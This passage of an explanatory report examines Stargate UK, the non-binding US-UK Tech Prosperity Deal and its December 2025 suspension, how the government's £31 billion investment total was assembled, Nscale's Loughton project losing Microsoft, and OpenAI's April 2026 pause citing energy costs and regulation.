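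Nscale had better access. It and the investment firm Brookfield met ministers in December 2024, but the government released only heavily redacted minutes. In June 2025, the technology department's director of AI opportunities became chief strategy officer of Nscale's British business, and the department published the advice it had given on the move. The appointment gave Nscale a senior executive who knew the government's AI policy from the inside, but it does not show that anyone acted improperly or that the move influenced the choice of Cobalt Park.

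Spotlight on Corruption based its findings on 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). The figures cover only ministers and the most senior civil servants. More junior officials may have spoken to councils and residents much more often, and councils could make their case in applications. The group also campaigns on the issue and wants a pause on new zones. Even so, its figures show who could speak directly to decision-makers.

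The government replied that it welcomed the views of environmental groups and that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them".

### The two sites in 2026

The zone's published ambitions barely changed after OpenAI paused Stargate UK. In May 2026, the North East Combined Authority's *North East AI Growth Zone Prospectus* (2026), a draft for consultation, still described Cobalt Park and Cambois as the zone's two main sites and repeated the figures of £30 billion and more than 5,000 jobs. It called the £10 billion for Blyth "committed" and said more would come as "global partners scale their activity here".

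At Cobalt Park, the existing offices and data centres remain, and OpenAI has not ruled out returning. At Blyth, Blackstone's project was still going ahead in July 2026. In November, Corner asked whether the project would be another false dawn like Britishvolt, and argued that Northumberland needs industries that grow from within the region. Blackstone has far more money than Britishvolt did, so a sudden collapse is less likely. But even if it finishes all ten data centres, they could provide far fewer permanent jobs than the 3,000 Britishvolt promised.

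## What did the two governments sign at Chequers?

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. It is a non-binding memorandum on cooperation in AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology, and the security of research and telecoms. The two governments tied it to a wider, unfinished trade deal, and the US suspended the memorandum within three months.

### What the memorandum covers

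*The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the business group BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 individual commitments in the text. The word "commitment" overstates most of them, because the governments mostly list things they "intend" to do. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives the full text. The table summarises the areas other than AI.

| Area | What the governments intend to do |
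|---|---|
| Civil nuclear and fusion | Review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one; end all reliance on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028; share fusion research |
| Quantum technology | Set up a taskforce on measuring the performance of quantum computers; run a competition for new algorithms; start an exchange programme for companies |
| Research security | Share ways of spotting threats to universities, research organisations and companies |
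| Telecoms and navigation | Do joint research on 6G; protect the timing signals that critical infrastructure relies on |

The nuclear part is the most specific, with several target dates. None of the AI provisions has one.

The governments also plan to work together on "securing and scaling private capital" for new technologies. This is the closest they came to mentioning the £31 billion of company pledges, and they named no investor or amount.

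### The AI provisions

The governments wrote that they "intend to collaborate closely in the build-out of powerful AI infrastructure". Further down, they described this as "exploring opportunities for collaboration" on secure infrastructure and AI hardware. They did not specify any builders, sites, deadlines or sources of funding.

The two governments were clearer about computing power for research. They plan to run joint programmes in areas such as cancer medicine and fusion, and to give them computing time through two existing public schemes, the US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource. For example, a British team working with an American one might get time on machines in both countries. These schemes serve scientists, whereas Stargate UK was to be a commercial service for OpenAI's customers.

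In the provision most relevant to Stargate UK, the governments say they want to promote American and British AI exports that offer "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". A stack is a set of technologies in which each layer relies on the one below, and Stargate UK would have combined all three layers. The provision treats both countries' exporters equally, but American companies dominate the market for chips and models.

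The fourth main provision links the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with Britain's AI Security Institute. The two bodies are to exchange staff, study the abilities of the most advanced models, and work on metrology, the science of measurement. In AI, this means finding reliable ways to test what a model can do, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes the deal as strengthening and refocusing this existing partnership. The work could well involve OpenAI's models, but it would not depend on whether they ran in Newcastle or Texas.

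The governments also agreed to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* think the commitment could influence how British law develops over the coming years. Any influence would be political, since the memorandum does not require either country to change its laws.

### Why people thought it was one deal

The memorandum does not name OpenAI, Nscale, NVIDIA or any other company, nor does it mention Cobalt Park or any other data centre site. It gives no number of GPUs, power capacity or sum of money.

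The British government did the most to create the impression that Stargate UK was part of the memorandum. In a press release on 16 September, two days before the signing, it said American firms were backing the "historic agreement" with £31 billion and that "this landmark deal is already bearing fruit". Reporters could not compare the press release with the memorandum until the text came out on the 18th, and by then most had already written about the investments.

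The governments had expressly avoided committing any money, but many news outlets merged their agreement with the companies' pledges. MPR News' *Trump and Starmer sign a tech deal before holding private talks* (2025) reported that the deal "includes a U.K. arm of Stargate". ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* calls it a "$42 billion agreement", using the dollar value of the companies' pledges.

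*U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), which the law firm Hogan Lovells published the day after the signing, describes the memorandum as "relatively light on detail" and attributes most of the publicity around it to the company investments.

The journalists' mistake is understandable because the companies and governments made their announcements in the same week, technology executives including Jensen Huang attended the reception at Chequers, and the export provision describes projects like Stargate UK. But when the American government suspended the memorandum in December, the mistake led some journalists to tell readers that a deal worth tens of billions was on hold.

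### Section III: the legal terms

Section III of the memorandum contains four important terms:

- It does not create "any legally binding obligations", so neither government could take the other to court for ignoring it.
- It does not commit either government to spending money. A joint research programme would need a separate budget.
- Either government can end it by giving written notice. The two would then try to agree on an end date, and if they could not, it would end 180 days after the notice.
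- It "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal.

The Economic Prosperity Deal is the trade framework that the two countries announced on 8 May 2025. In *What the UK-US ‘trade deal’ means for businesses*, Dean and Coutts call it the first of its kind. The deal reduced some of the tariffs Trump had imposed earlier that year, including those on British cars. In return, Britain opened its market to more American beef, with a duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes. But the deal set out general terms and left much of the detail to later negotiations. In May the two sides had promised to settle steel tariffs within weeks, but by the state visit those talks had stalled, with the tariff still at 25%.

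The governments did not define "substantive progress", set a date for it or appoint anyone to judge it, so each could decide for itself whether it had happened. Since the trade framework covered so many industries, the US could nearly always find one where it was unhappy with progress.

The same clause gave Britain the right to delay the memorandum, but Britain had more to lose from a delay. Starmer had called the memorandum "a generational step change" in relations with the United States, so a suspension would embarrass him much more than Trump. It would also do the American government very little harm.

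Nothing in the memorandum was binding, so the American government could have stopped cooperating even without this clause. But the clause gave it a reason that Britain had already accepted in writing. It could also pause the memorandum without formally ending it, which made the threat easier to use and to withdraw.

As a result, the timetable had no start date. The governments planned to set up a working group of ministers within six months of the memorandum taking effect, and to review progress within twelve. If it had taken effect on signing, the working group would have been due by 18 March 2026.

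### The suspension of December 2025

The New York Times reported in mid-December 2025 that the United States had suspended the memorandum, and British officials confirmed it. The suspension had begun the week before, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, citing the Financial Times. That was a few weeks after Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, kept Britain's digital services tax in her autumn Budget. The timing suggests the tax was one of the causes, but American negotiators were also pressing Britain on several other subjects.

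The digital services tax is a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The tax raises around £800 million a year, which implies about £40 billion of taxed revenue. The British government introduced it in 2020 because it thought these companies were paying too little tax in the countries where their users lived.

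Both Trump administrations have argued that the tax discriminates against American companies, which pay most of it. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes in the United States, complained in *US-UK Trade Deal Disappoints* that the May trade framework had left the tax in place.

The second dispute was over the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that lets the regulator Ofcom require internet companies to protect users from harmful content. American officials object to its effect on American platforms. Kirkwood thinks online safety may be even more contentious than the tax.

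The third was food. British rules bar the chlorine-washed chicken and hormone-treated beef that American farmers would like to sell in Britain. Sylhet Mirror's *US puts £31bn tech 'prosperity deal' with Britain on ice* (2025), a reprint of a Guardian report, notes that Labour promised in its election manifesto not to weaken farming standards.

Britain had not agreed in May to give way on the tax or food standards. The trade framework "affirms" that imported food must meet the importing country's health rules, according to TechInformed. Washington was therefore using a clause about progress on the framework to seek concessions beyond it. American officials could reply that they had always meant the May terms as a starting point. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) describes the suspension as leverage in the continuing talks.

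British officials played down the pause. One told the Guardian that it was "the usual bit of hardball negotiations by the Americans", and said a pharmaceuticals deal had also been on and off before the two sides completed it. Ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or tax, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). Peter Kyle, who had signed the OpenAI memorandum as technology secretary, was by then trade secretary and had been in Washington for talks the week before. Both sides agreed to continue the talks in January.

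### Talks and tariff threats in 2026

According to Kirkwood, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks on the memorandum had restarted, but the two sides still could not agree on the digital services tax or online safety.

Trump then began to threaten Britain directly. In April he said he might "impose a big tariff on the UK" over the tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). At that rate, an American importer of a £30,000 British car would owe £30,000 in tariffs.

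A tariff like that would mainly hurt British manufacturers, who do not pay the digital services tax. Business groups warned that the dispute could cost them billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*). The British government was therefore weighing about £800 million a year in tax revenue against a potentially much larger loss of exports.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. Before taking office, he had suggested that he would enforce technology regulation more strongly and drop what he saw as Starmer's "tech boosterism". But PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before he became prime minister, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies.

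In August the American government warned that its 100% tariff threat was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Starmer's ministers had taken a firmer position in public, but in the spring of 2025 they privately drew up plans to reduce what American companies paid by spreading the tax across more firms. Politico reported that Burnham's government wanted to keep the tax until an international replacement was in place.

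On 21 September, a group of civil society organisations sent him a letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), asking him instead to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Extending it could make OpenAI liable. The tax does not currently cover selling chips or renting out data centres, so NVIDIA and Nscale have little direct interest in the dispute.

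Burnham met Trump in New York the next day. He planned to announce a separate agreement on AI for defence, according to *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026). The governments could evidently still cooperate on AI while the Tech Prosperity Deal was stalled. In late October, Kirkwood described the memorandum's future as uncertain, with the disputes over tax and online safety still unresolved.

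### Did the suspension affect Stargate UK?

There is no good evidence that the stall in negotiations affected the companies' investment plans. BBC News' *Negotiations over US-UK tech deal stall* (2025) reported that the plans were "believed" to be unaffected. This is weak reassurance, because the BBC did not say who believed it, and Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had not yet answered its questions. The Washington Examiner reported the same thing but relied on the BBC.

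The structure of the two arrangements is better evidence. OpenAI, Nscale and NVIDIA did not need the memorandum to rent, install or supply GPUs in Britain, and even in full operation it would not have given them money, a grid connection or a customer. Trump's threatened tariffs would have applied to British goods entering the United States, whereas Stargate UK needed to import American chips.

The timing does not suggest a connection either. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, four months after the suspension and about two months after the talks had reportedly restarted. It cited energy costs and regulation.

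A long dispute over digital rules could have had an indirect effect by making American companies more cautious about Britain in general, or by making ministers less able to help them. The public evidence does not show this, though internal company documents might.

Kirkwood writes that companies have abandoned "investment pledges linked to the deal", and cites OpenAI's withdrawal. This is accurate if "linked" means that the governments publicised the pledges and the deal together, but it does not show that one failed because of the other.

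### Supporters and critics of the memorandum

The British government argued for the memorandum on the grounds that the two countries could do better research together than apart. Liz Kendall promised "life-saving treatments and faster medical breakthroughs". The government also expected cheaper and faster approval of nuclear power stations. *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), from the British technology trade body techUK, highlights the working group of ministers and the annual talks, which would give officials a regular reason to follow up on their plans if the memorandum comes into operation.

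Some critics think the deal contains too little. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that politicians like memoranda of understanding because these let them make important-sounding announcements without having to deliver anything. Section III supports this criticism. However, the AI institutes and research agencies can do useful work together without a treaty, and many already did.

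Others worry about what Britain might have given up. Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now, quoted by Common Dreams, said, "We don't know what we have given away", and feared concessions on regulation and the digital services tax. The published text contains none, and British officials denied at the time that they had made any. The suspension three months later also suggests that Washington had not got what it wanted on tax.

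RUSI reasonably asks about the terms of the American companies' investments. The memorandum does not include them, because the companies made those plans separately.

These two sets of criticisms are compatible. Britain gains little from the memorandum and gives up little under it, but ministers could still make large concessions in other negotiations to get it working again.

The Trade Justice Movement, a coalition of British campaign groups, examined one of those negotiations in *The Price of the Deal*, an October 2026 report on a proposed UK–US digital trade agreement. The agreement is separate from the memorandum and could have much more legal force. AFTINET, an Australian trade campaign group, says in its summary, *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*, that the main concern is rules protecting source code and algorithms, which recent American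 trade agreements all contain. If a British regulator wanted an independent audit of an AI model before hospitals used it, the developer might argue that the trade agreement protected it from having to reveal how the model worked.

The Trade Justice Movement also warns that broad rules against discrimination could make it harder for Ofcom to get information from platforms and could be used to challenge the digital services tax, even if the agreement did not ban the tax. These predictions are based on the terms of other countries' agreements, and British negotiators could still seek exceptions for safety testing and tax. How hard they push will depend partly on how seriously they take Trump's tariff threats.

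## How was the £31 billion counted, and how much of it was Stargate UK?

The British government's £31 billion total almost certainly contained no money for Stargate UK. The government published the total in its press release of 16 September 2025 without explaining the calculation. But seven companies in the release pledged specific sums, which add up to about £31.4 billion.

| Company | Pledge | Period | Purpose |
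|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | 2025 to 2028 | AI infrastructure and ongoing operations |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years | Capital spending, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Not given | Data centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Until 2030 | Its British business, including new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Not given | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
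| BlackRock | £500 million | Not given | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Two years | A larger London headquarters and more staff |
| OpenAI, Nscale and NVIDIA, for Stargate UK | No figure | Not given | Running OpenAI's models in Britain |
| Total | About £31.4 billion | | |

This is a reconstruction, and officials may have done the sum differently. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that Microsoft's pledge was more than two-thirds of the technology investment that companies were announcing in Britain that week, according to The Verge's *Microsoft trumps Google with $30 billion investment in the UK*. The reconstruction is consistent with his statement, since Microsoft's £22 billion is 70% of £31.4 billion.

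At least one other combination also comes to about £31 billion without Stargate UK. It replaces AI Pathfinder with IonQ, an American quantum computing company that had agreed a $1 billion merger with the British start-up Oxford Ionics, and totals about £31.2 billion. Including IonQ would fit the government's description of the £31 billion as partly for quantum computers.

The £31 billion could include an unpublished government estimate for Stargate UK, but only a small one. The six American companies in the table account for £30.4 billion, and ministers would presumably have advertised £32 billion if the total had reached it. That leaves at most £1.6 billion for Stargate UK, or about 5% of the total. This would cover the rough estimate of £730 million for its first 8,000 GPUs, but not the £2.8 billion for all 31,000.

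Any report of a "£31 billion Stargate UK" is therefore wrong. Journalists more often confused the total with the Tech Prosperity Deal. BBC News' *Nvidia boss says UK will be 'AI superpower'*, for example, describes "a £31bn agreement, dubbed the 'Tech Prosperity Deal'", between ministers and several American companies.

### What the companies were promising to pay for

The companies were planning to spend the £31 billion over several years, and much of it was for running businesses they already had. The government nevertheless wrote that the money had "been injected into the UK today".

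Microsoft's $30 billion pledge included $15 billion for building cloud and AI infrastructure and $15 billion for ongoing operations, including its 6,000 British employees (Microsoft, 2025). Some of them develop AI models or run data centres, but others make games or sell software. At the government's exchange rate, these running costs come to about £11 billion, more than a third of the £31 billion package. Microsoft also counted spending from the start of 2025, so part of the period had passed before the announcement.

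Google's £5 billion also combined construction with other costs, including research and engineering, some of it at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London. Google did not publish a breakdown, so the share for new data centres is unknown.

The total is hard to compare with other figures because the pledges cover different periods. If Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Scale AI each spread their spending evenly, together they would spend about £8 billion a year until Google's two years ended, and much less afterwards. The other three companies gave no timetable. Investment in British digital infrastructure came to £11.2 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*, but this is only a loose comparison because the pledges also cover wages and research.

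The government's presentation of the package also had smaller problems. It credited the £31 billion to "America's top technology and AI firms", but described AI Pathfinder as "UK-based" in the same release. It also listed BlackRock's £500 million without qualification, whereas NVIDIA wrote that BlackRock had "recently announced" it would invest "up to" that amount.

### Older pledges and NVIDIA's £11 billion

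The government was more careful to exclude some older promises. Salesforce had pledged $4 billion in 2023, and the reconstruction adds up to £31 billion only if officials counted just the $2 billion it later added to that pledge. They also seem to have left out CoreWeave's earlier £1 billion.

Further down the release, the government mentioned "renewed commitments" from Oracle, worth $5 billion over five years, and an £8 billion plan that Amazon had announced earlier in 2025. Including both would have raised the total from £31 billion to about £43 billion. The release also mentions Blackstone's £10 billion for Blyth, which was part of the growth zone's £30 billion but does not fit into the £31 billion total. A reader could easily have assumed that all of these were new and part of the same package.

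NVIDIA's figure of up to £11 billion for 120,000 GPUs in Britain should not be added to the £31 billion either. It covers chips for Loughton and CoreWeave, so it overlaps with the pledges from Microsoft and CoreWeave. NVIDIA's David Hogan said the figure included land, power and operations as well as chip orders, according to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*.

The £11 billion may not all have been for Britain. ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster* reports that Hogan said it also covered the GPUs Nscale planned to install abroad. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's release, which links the money to the 120,000 British GPUs. If the money also covered Nscale's 240,000 overseas GPUs, the cost would be only about £31,000 per GPU, including buildings. The first phase of Stargate Norway was expected to cost around £80,000 per GPU, so NVIDIA's written version is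 more plausible.

### The £150 billion and £250 billion totals

On 17 September the government announced a much larger figure, £150 billion, for investment in Britain by American companies in every industry. Most of it came from Blackstone. According to the notes in the UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit*, Blackstone reaffirmed its £10 billion for data centres and added £90 billion, for a total of £100 billion over ten years. The government counted only the £90 billion as new.

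Blackstone was "aiming to invest in excess of £100 billion of assets" in Britain. An investment firm can meet that target by buying existing companies and buildings, so the figure does not show how much Blackstone would build.

The £150 billion package also contains nearly all of the £31 billion. The government listed the six American technology companies again, but not AI Pathfinder. It also listed Stargate UK, again without a sum. The pledges with a cash value total less than £140 billion, and the government did not explain the difference. It may have counted part of a nuclear power programme, for which it gave an estimate of "economic value" rather than a sum to be invested.

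At Chequers the next day, Keir Starmer used a still larger number, describing the deals as "£250 billion flowing both ways across the Atlantic" (UK government, *PM's remarks at the State Visit business event*, 2025). That total included money that British companies planned to invest in the United States, such as $30 billion from the drug company GSK.

| Total | What it covered | How it relates to the £31 billion |
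|---|---|---|
| £31 billion | Technology companies' plans in Britain | |
| £150 billion | American companies' plans in Britain, in all industries | Contains nearly all of it |
| £250 billion | Investment in both directions | Contains the £150 billion |
| £280 billion | Investment in both directions, plus British government purchases from American companies | Contains the £150 billion |

The £280 billion total appears only in the government's notes. About £60 billion of it was money the British government expected to pay American companies over five years, for projects such as the Met Office's supercomputer and an NHS data system. The public sector was already spending around £10 billion a year with American companies, so most of the £60 billion would continue existing spending. Subtracting the £60 billion leaves £220 billion, so the notes do not explain Starmer's £250 billion either.

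Some coverage attached the largest figure, £250 billion, to the technology agreement. Kaye's headline, *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*, does this, though the article separates the totals. Kaye also names Microsoft as a partner in Stargate UK, but Microsoft was never one.

### Why imported chips add little to the British economy

A company can spend a lot on a British data centre without much of the money reaching British workers or businesses. GPUs and the equipment around them are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, and Britain imports them.

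The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in a country. The ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, calculates it in several ways, one of which is to add up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends £100 million on a data centre, split in the same way as NVIDIA's £11 billion. It would spend £70 million on computing and networking equipment. If it imported all of this equipment, investment and imports would each rise by £70 million, so the purchase would not change GDP.

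The other £30 million, for land, power and buildings, would do more for Britain because it would pay for local builders and electricians. But part of it might go on imported cooling systems or generators, and any money spent on land would not count towards GDP, because buying land only changes who owns it. The immediate addition would therefore be less than £30 million. The same calculation for the first phase of Stargate UK gives at most about £220 million out of £730 million.

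Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that even in the United States, the AI investment boom raises measured growth by less than its size suggests, because companies import so much of their AI hardware. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because the statistics omit the value that NVIDIA creates by designing chips that other companies make and sell abroad. It estimates that correcting this would add about 0.3 percentage points to American growth. Britain would benefit much less from such a correction, although Arm presumably earns fees when NVIDIA uses its designs.

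Microsoft's running costs are less impressive as "investment", but a larger share of them probably stays in Britain because they include British salaries. However, Microsoft was already paying many of those salaries.

Supporters of the investment expect the main benefits to come later. Once a data centre is running, it employs technicians and sells a service, which adds to GDP. Its customers may also become more productive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told BBC News that he hoped to see AI raise economic growth in perhaps five years instead of ten. Microsoft gave the example of Vodafone, where staff testing Microsoft's AI assistant saved four hours a week. Such gains could eventually be worth far more than the construction work, but many British companies could also get them from a data centre abroad.

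### Loughton: from announcement to withdrawal

Nscale's Loughton project, which was separate from Stargate UK, shows that one pledge can appear in several announcements without producing a data centre.

Nscale (2025) announced the Loughton site on 13 January 2025 as part of its $2.5 billion plan for Britain. It said the site could hold up to 45,000 GPUs and would be "live in Q4 2026". It expected the project to create 500 construction jobs and 250 permanent ones. Nscale also planned to start building several smaller, modular data centres in Britain in the second half of 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the investment "shows real confidence in our blueprint".

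Microsoft joined in September, when the companies announced 23,040 GPUs for the site. That was about half of the 45,000 Nscale had given in January, but the plan had probably not shrunk that much, because the September number was for the first 50 megawatts. The 45,000 GPUs would have needed nearly all of the 90 megawatts that Nscale hoped to have eventually.

By then, the same building was part of three totals: Nscale's $2.5 billion, Microsoft's £22 billion and NVIDIA's £11 billion.

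Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, writes that Nscale announced the Loughton site in September 2025, but Nscale's own releases show that it did so eight months earlier. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, gives early 2027 as the original opening date, but the releases give an earlier one.

| Date | Source of the estimate | When Loughton would be ready |
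|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Nscale | Live in the last quarter of 2026 |
| September 2025 | Nscale | GPUs delivered in the first quarter of 2027 |
| October 2025 | Nscale | GPUs in place from the first quarter of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Grid officials, according to press reports | No grid power until the 2030s |

The project had therefore slipped by about a quarter before Microsoft's involvement became public.

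In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into British AI pledges and called some of them "phantom investments". Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) reports that the Guardian found the Loughton site was still a scaffolding yard about nine months before Nscale's original opening date. The Guardian also questioned whether some of the companies' announced investments were new, and whether the jobs existed.

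The Guardian also asked DSIT about Nscale's $2.5 billion, and the department acknowledged that there was no contract for this investment, despite a press release to the contrary. This concerned Nscale's January promise, not Microsoft's later agreement to rent computing capacity at Loughton. It is unclear whom Nscale would have signed a contract with, since a company does not normally need one with the government to invest its own money.

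Despite the scaffolding yard, Loughton could still have succeeded, because Nscale had a customer and could have started building late. Electricity was the more serious problem. On 3 October 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the site could not get enough power from the grid. The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day.

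Both companies played down the decision. In BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), a Microsoft spokesperson said the decision "relates to a single site" and the company was still committed to working with Nscale. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it remained committed to Loughton, where it was exploring other sources of power. It was also looking at further sites in Britain.

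Nscale can reasonably argue that it does not control the grid, but in January 2025 it had described the site as "equipped to support 50MW". It may have meant that the site was large enough for that much computing equipment, not that it had a suitable grid connection, but few readers would have noticed the difference.

The companies were probably right that their wider relationship would survive. Nscale (2025) said in October 2025 that Microsoft had ordered about 52,000 GPUs for Narvik in Norway, more than twice the number planned for Loughton. Wheatley reports that people still believed the companies' other projects were on track, although one of Nscale's Norwegian sites had had cooling leaks and a fire.

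Britain lost more than Microsoft did. At the rough average of £92,000 per GPU, Loughton's first phase would have cost about £2.1 billion, or 7% of the £31 billion package. Microsoft won't necessarily spend that much less in Britain, because it was going to rent the capacity and could use the money at other British sites. It has until the end of 2028 to keep Smith's September 2025 promise that it would be "good for every cent of this investment".

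### Who checks whether companies keep their promises?

DSIT told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Ministers took the same position on Nscale that month, telling parliament that delivery was a matter for the investor.

This position has some good reasons behind it. The companies were pledging their own money, and a business should be free to change its plans when costs rise or a grid connection falls through. Patrick Sullivan, head of the think tank Parliament Street, called for a public inquiry into how "this money was allocated" and spoke of wasteful spending. He seems to have treated private pledges as public money.

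But ministers were using the pledges as evidence that their policies worked. If they add up companies' promises and publish the total, they should also be able to report how much the companies later spend. DSIT could do this without a full audit by publishing a yearly list showing which sites have planning permission, power and working computers.

The department rejected the description "phantom investments", saying that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since the government took office and had grown 23 times faster than the wider economy in the previous year. The growth figure suggests that much of the sector's activity is real. The £100 billion is weaker evidence. If it consists largely of announcements like Nscale's, it has the problem the Guardian described.

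Companies have kept at least some of the promises in the package. Google opened its data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire on the day of the announcement. But it must have paid for most of the construction before then, so the opening was better evidence of its past investment than of how it would spend the next £5 billion. Microsoft can keep much of the half of its pledge that covers operations simply by continuing to run its British business.

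## What became of the promises, and why?

OpenAI had not rented any GPUs for Stargate UK by the end of the first quarter of 2026, and on 9 April it said the project was on hold. It blamed energy costs and regulation. Both probably played a part, but OpenAI was also cutting spending elsewhere and had no contract in Britain to break.

### The pause and the reaction

According to Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations*, Politico was the first to report the pause, on 8 April 2026. OpenAI emailed a statement to Bloomberg the next day. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) carries a fuller version, in which OpenAI said it would "move forward when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. OpenAI did not say what energy price or change in the law would be enough.

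In the quoted statement, OpenAI wrote that "we continue to explore Stargate UK" and did not use the word "pause". On paper, its position had hardly changed since September, when it promised to "explore offtake", except that it no longer gave numbers or a date. Verdict reported more plainly that OpenAI had not gone ahead with leasing the chips.

DSIT replied that it was working to "create the right conditions for investment", using OpenAI's phrase. It said it was still working with OpenAI and other companies to increase Britain's computing capacity. It did not dispute OpenAI's reasons or offer anything new.

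Opposition politicians blamed the government. Conservative shadow science minister Ben Spencer said Labour had put "courting big tech headlines" ahead of British start-ups and the basic conditions for investment. Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson Victoria Collins called the pause a "wake-up call" on energy prices and infrastructure, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. Labour MP Clive Lewis also accused his own party's government of caring more about announcements than delivery.

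Some of the coverage exaggerated what Britain had lost. The £31 billion in the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* is the total for the whole package of company pledges, and Stargate UK probably contributed nothing to it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk* uses the jobs figure for the entire North East growth zone.

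There was no public sign of a restart by early December 2026. The government has not changed direction, and in November the growth minister said data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" projects (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

### Was electricity too expensive?

British industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web. A data centre uses power day and night, so the difference adds up quickly. The first phase of Stargate UK would have needed about 17 megawatts. At full load all year, it would use:

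17 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 149,000 megawatt-hours

Large customers negotiate their own prices, which also vary from year to year, so the table shows the yearly bill at three round British prices. The last column assumes that the price at an American or Norwegian site would be a quarter of the British price.

| Assumed British price per megawatt-hour | Yearly bill in Britain | Yearly bill in the US or Norway |
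|---|---|---|
| £150 | £22 million | £6 million |
| £200 | £30 million | £7 million |
| £250 | £37 million | £9 million |

At the middle price, running the cluster in Britain would cost about £22 million more a year. For all 31,000 GPUs, which would need about 67 megawatts, the extra cost would be about £88 million a year. Nscale would have paid the electricity bill, but it would presumably have passed it on to OpenAI in the rent.

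Electricity would have been a large expense, but the GPUs and other computing and networking equipment would have cost much more, at roughly £510 million for the first phase, or about £100 million a year if the equipment lasted five years. Adding electricity brings the yearly cost to about £132 million in Britain and £109 million abroad. By this rough estimate, which leaves out buildings and staff, the British site would have cost about a fifth more to run.

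OpenAI had proposed Stargate UK for customers who needed their data processed in Britain. A cheaper site in Norway could not meet that need, so OpenAI could not choose between the two on cost alone. It might also have been able to pass on some of the extra cost of a British site, since it already charges API customers 10% more for data residency on its newer models.

OpenAI must also have known in September 2025 that British electricity was expensive. A commentary in The National (2026) puts prices at about 75% above their pre-2021 level, and much of that rise came during the European energy crisis of the next two years.

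By April, the outlook had changed. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which was pushing up energy prices. The National reports that the International Monetary Fund warned in March that Britain was particularly exposed because it relies heavily on gas-fired power stations. A company signing a multi-year rental agreement would worry about that exposure, even if it expected the war to be short.

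In November 2025, the British government promised a growth zone discount of up to £14 per megawatt-hour on electricity. This would save a 17-megawatt cluster about £2 million a year, or roughly a tenth of the extra cost at the middle price. The saving would not be enough to make Britain competitive on price.

Access to power was a separate problem at both Loughton and Cobalt Park. But OpenAI mentioned only the cost of energy, and Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026), which reported the delay to Loughton's power supply, came out more than five months after the pause.

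### Which regulation did OpenAI mean?

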